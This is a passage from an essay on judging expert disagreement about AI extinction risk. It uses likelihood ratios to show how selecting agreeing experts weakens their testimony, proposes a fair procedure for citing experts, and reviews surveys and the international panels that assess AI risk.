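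In the AI debate, Hinton and LeCun similarly disagree about more than the risk of extinction. They also disagree about how much language models understand, whether capable machines would seek power and how easily engineers could prevent it. Each can therefore deny that the other is his peer on extinction. When Hinton complained in 2023 that LeCun was ignoring "equally qualified experts", LeCun could have answered that people who were wrong about the other questions weren't equally qualified to judge this one.

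This reply protects the equal weight view but has a serious drawback. It describes how people do rate their opponents, and Elga deliberately leaves open how they ought to rate them. If every disagreement on a related question is a reason to downgrade an expert, each camp will end up counting only people who share its opinions as peers, and can then sincerely report that the competent people agree.

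A fairer rule would be to downgrade experts only for wrong answers to related questions that have since been settled. LeCun would lose credibility for claiming that no language model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, as would Hinton for his forecast about radiologists. Views on whether machines will seek power would not count against anyone yet. A layperson with no firm views on the related questions has even less excuse to downgrade experts, because she can't copy Ann's reasoning. She should start by treating similarly qualified experts as equals.

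### What selected testimony is worth

If you choose an expert for agreeing with you, the expert's opinion can be almost worthless as evidence, even when the expert is competent and honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts judge independently and each says "the risk is serious" with a probability of 0.7 if it is serious and 0.3 if it isn't.

If a listener picks one expert at random and hears that the risk is serious, the likelihood ratio is

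0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33

A listener who had put the chance of serious risk at 10% should raise it to about 21%.

Now suppose that a campaigner has 20 experts to choose from and quotes one who says the risk is serious. The listener learns only that at least one of the 20 says so. The chance that all 20 would have said otherwise is 0.3 multiplied by itself 20 times if the risk is serious, and 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times if it isn't. The ratio is therefore

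(1 − 0.3²⁰) / (1 − 0.7²⁰) = 1.001

The campaigner could almost certainly have found such an expert in either case, so the listener learns nothing from the quotation. The same is true when a skeptic searches those 20 for one calm expert.

| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, picked at random, says the risk is serious | 2.33 | 21% |
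| At least one expert in a pool of three says so | 1.48 | 14% |
| At least one expert in a pool of 20 says so | 1.001 | 10% |
| In a pool of three, two say so and one doesn't | 2.33 | 21% |
| The same tally, but one of the two copied the other | 1 | 10% |

A tally of two against one gives the same ratio as one worried expert chosen at random, because one of the two worried experts cancels out the calm one. If the other worried expert copied her worried colleague, the listener has only one independent opinion on each side and should stay at 10%. If she copies him half the time and otherwise thinks for herself, the ratio is about 1.3 and the listener should go up to 13%.

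An expert whom a campaigner picks for agreeing provides little evidence, even if experts are very reliable. If each expert were independently right nine times out of ten, one picked at random would be 9 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. But a campaigner searching a pool of 20 for an expert who agrees would be only about 1.14 times as likely to find one for a true claim as for a false one.

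A longer list can be much stronger evidence, depending on the size of the pool. With the original figures, learning that at least ten out of 20 experts call the risk serious gives a ratio of about 20, but the ratio falls to almost exactly 1 if the pool is 100, because a campaigner could expect to find ten such experts whether or not the danger was real. Even with a pool of 20, if the other ten experts all said that the risk wasn't serious, the full tally would be a tie with a ratio of 1, and a campaigner who left them out would make it look like strong evidence.

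### A procedure

A person who wants to cite experts fairly, on either side, could follow five steps:

1. Fix the question and the expert pool before looking at anyone's opinion. The question needs an outcome and a date, and the pool needs a rule that someone else could apply, such as "everyone who published at these six conferences last year".
2. Publish the test of competence and explain why it bears on the question.
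3. Apply every discount to everyone in the pool. If working for an AI company or speaking outside one's field lowers the weight of a worried expert, it lowers the weight of a calm one by as much.
4. Report the whole spread of answers, and say how many people gave none.
5. Imagine the same evidence with the conclusion reversed, and ask whether you would still accept it.

The order matters because someone who has already seen the opinions can always find a plausible test of competence that favours one side. The last step is easy and probably catches the most mistakes, but it depends on imagining honestly, and the people in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues might have failed it without noticing. Asking an opponent to check the pool and the discounts would work better.

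A journalist with two hours to write an article can't do all of this. She can still say how she found her expert and mention a well-qualified one who disagrees.

### The three laureates, two surveys and a letter

For the three laureates, the question might be whether advanced AI carries a serious chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control this century. The pool is reasonably fair, because the Association for Computing Machinery chose them together years before their dispute over AI risk. It is also arbitrary, because the Turing Award has gone to other people for work on AI, including Judea Pearl. A speaker who counts only these three should explain why.

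All three won the same prize, so it is equal evidence of their competence, and LeCun and Bengio each have an interest that is a reason to give their views less weight. An honest writer would then report that two of the three consider the danger serious and one dismisses it. On the invented figures above, this gives a ratio of at most 2.33, and less to the extent that Hinton and Bengio influenced each other.

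Suppose the evidence were reversed, so that Bengio sided with LeCun and only Hinton was worried. If a risk proponent would then say that three people prove nothing, they shouldn't make much of the actual two-to-one split in their favor. If a skeptic would then say that the founders of deep learning reject the danger, they have to accept, by the same reasoning, that the founders now affirm it.

The same steps help with ESPAI and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL. The two teams asked different questions, so writers should give ESPAI more weight on whether researchers take extinction seriously and the UCL survey more weight on what researchers are thinking about. Writers who trust either survey less because some people didn't respond should trust both less, though the reduction should be somewhat smaller for ESPAI, which had a higher response rate.

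If ESPAI's typical respondent had put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and 40% of the UCL respondents had named extinction as their main worry, skeptics would probably be defending AI Impacts and risk proponents would be praising open questions for letting researchers answer in their own words. Anyone who can imagine changing sides in this way should report both surveys, along with the questions they asked, instead of looking for a reason to drop one.

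The 2023 Statement on AI Risk fixes what its signatories endorsed, as the first part of the procedure requires, but it doesn't identify the pool, because the list doesn't show how many AI scientists had the chance to sign. Suppose the pool was all 18,459 people whom AI Impacts reached for its 2023 survey. On the invented figures, about 5,500 of them would call the risk serious even if it weren't, so the organisers could easily have found the 300 or so who signed.

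If 300 AI scientists had instead signed a letter saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority, most risk proponents would immediately have asked how many others had refused to sign, and they would have been right to. The same question applies to the actual letter.

### Acting on a minority warning

Some risk proponents would object that this procedure treats two very different mistakes alike. A society that ignores a true warning of extinction may never recover, while one that heeds a false warning loses some years of progress. Waiting for better evidence may not help. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it.

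The objection is a good reason to act on a warning from a minority of experts, but it doesn't change the rules for what to believe. Suppose that one of three engineers warns that a dam may burst tonight. The mayor can order an evacuation while thinking that the other two are probably right, because an unnecessary night in a school hall does little harm. But she shouldn't tell the public that engineers expect the dam to burst. If she does and it holds, fewer people will leave their homes next time.

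Slowing AI also has high stakes. It could do far more harm than a night in a school hall, since it could delay the great benefits that Hinton himself expects in medicine. Some minority warnings are about caution itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Someone who resolved to act on every minority warning of disaster would have to both slow AI down and not slow it down. To choose, she has to ask which warning is more likely to be true and how much each policy would help, so she still needs an honest account of what experts believe.

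### When one side has better evidence

Equal rules don't guarantee equal results, and only people who confused the two would see every dispute as balanced. This answers the objection some might raise that equal rules reward the weaker side. Goldman compares creationists with evolutionary biologists. Even if creationists were more numerous, he wouldn't tell a novice to believe them, because he assumes that they depend much more on their leaders' opinions. On that assumption, creationists do far worse under the rule about independence, even though it applies to both groups.

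A rule that discounts experts with money in the AI industry might exclude more skeptics of AI risk than worried experts, while a rule that discounts members of a close-knit movement would mostly affect the worried ones. Neither result is unfair in itself, but it would be unfair to adopt only the rule that hurts the other side.

Goldman's example of a guru's followers is easy to misuse. LeCun could compare effective altruists to them, and a risk proponent could say the same about researchers who repeat LeCun's opinions. Either comparison needs evidence of how these people form their beliefs, such as whether they have ever publicly rejected something their leaders said, and not just of what they conclude.

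A journalist who applies the same rules to both sides won't necessarily give them equal space. If 97% of a well-chosen pool of experts held one view, quoting one expert from each side would be misleading. Surveys of AI researchers haven't found such broad agreement about extinction risk, so quoting only one side would also be misleading.

### Panels that try to report the whole range

Few readers will ever do this work themselves, which is one reason governments have set up panels to do it for them. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the government's 2024 notice about the report.

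As chair, Bengio has a great deal of power over the reports. The rules for the first one, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let him choose the writers and make the final decision on its scope and wording. They also required the report to draw on experts with a breadth of views, disclose contributors' interests and explain objectively where experts disagree. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write that the more than 100 independent experts who contributed collectively had full discretion over the content.

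The first report's rules on dissent protected some contributors better than others. Members of the advisory panel who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers, who were likely to know the evidence best, had no such right. A skeptical writer whom the chair overruled could have ended up named on the report with no record of his objection. The January 2025 report did at least acknowledge that its authors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. Readers can see from this that the report isn't unanimous, but not how its authors divide on any question.

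The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, said the report had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope and limited set of participants. A skeptic could also object to the chair. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and his views probably influenced which writers he chose or which risks got the most space. This objection is reasonable, because if Britain had commissioned LeCun and given him the last word, risk proponents would have wanted to know who could overrule him. None of this shows that Bengio slanted the report, and a critic who suspects he did should look for a study that it left out or misdescribed.

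The United Nations spread the power more widely. It announced an open call for nominations (United Nations, 2025), and the General Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years, drawn from all five of the UN's regional groups and from fields including technical AI, safety, policy and ethics. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other body. They elected two chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who signed Mozilla's statement on openness. But Bengio now has a leading role in both main international assessments, so readers shouldn't treat agreement between the two as two independent findings.

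Neither panel was chosen to be a representative sample of expert opinion. Governments nominated people partly to get a spread of countries, and nobody tried to make the share of members who fear extinction match the share among AI researchers. A hundred experts who worked on one text have also read each other's drafts and agreed on common wording, so their views are far from independent. Their advantage over survey respondents is that they can challenge each other's reasons.

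The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus, and it did this well on jobs. Its preliminary report presents conflicting evidence side by side, so readers can begin to ask why it conflicts. American data show a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect.

Its executive summary is less informative about loss of control. It says that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It gives no probability, so a member who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could accept those sentences as easily as one who put it at 30%. A general disclaimer says that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every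 point, but it doesn't say who objected to what. The panel had only about three months to write the report after its first meeting, which may partly explain these omissions.

Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a more formal system, with notes of dissenting opinions and an advisory council that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. Voting would prevent a single member from blocking a text or watering it down until everyone could sign it. But on a body of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27, so 13 members could lose every vote, and without the notes of dissent, readers would not learn that about a third of the panel disagreed.

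Asking the members for numbers would be simpler. The United Nations has said that the panel will issue further assessments and short briefs on particular themes. For one of these, the panel could ask all 40 members, anonymously, how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI by 2050, and print every answer with a few sentences of reasons. Forty people still couldn't speak for the field. Members might also reasonably refuse to guess, but the panel could print how many refused.
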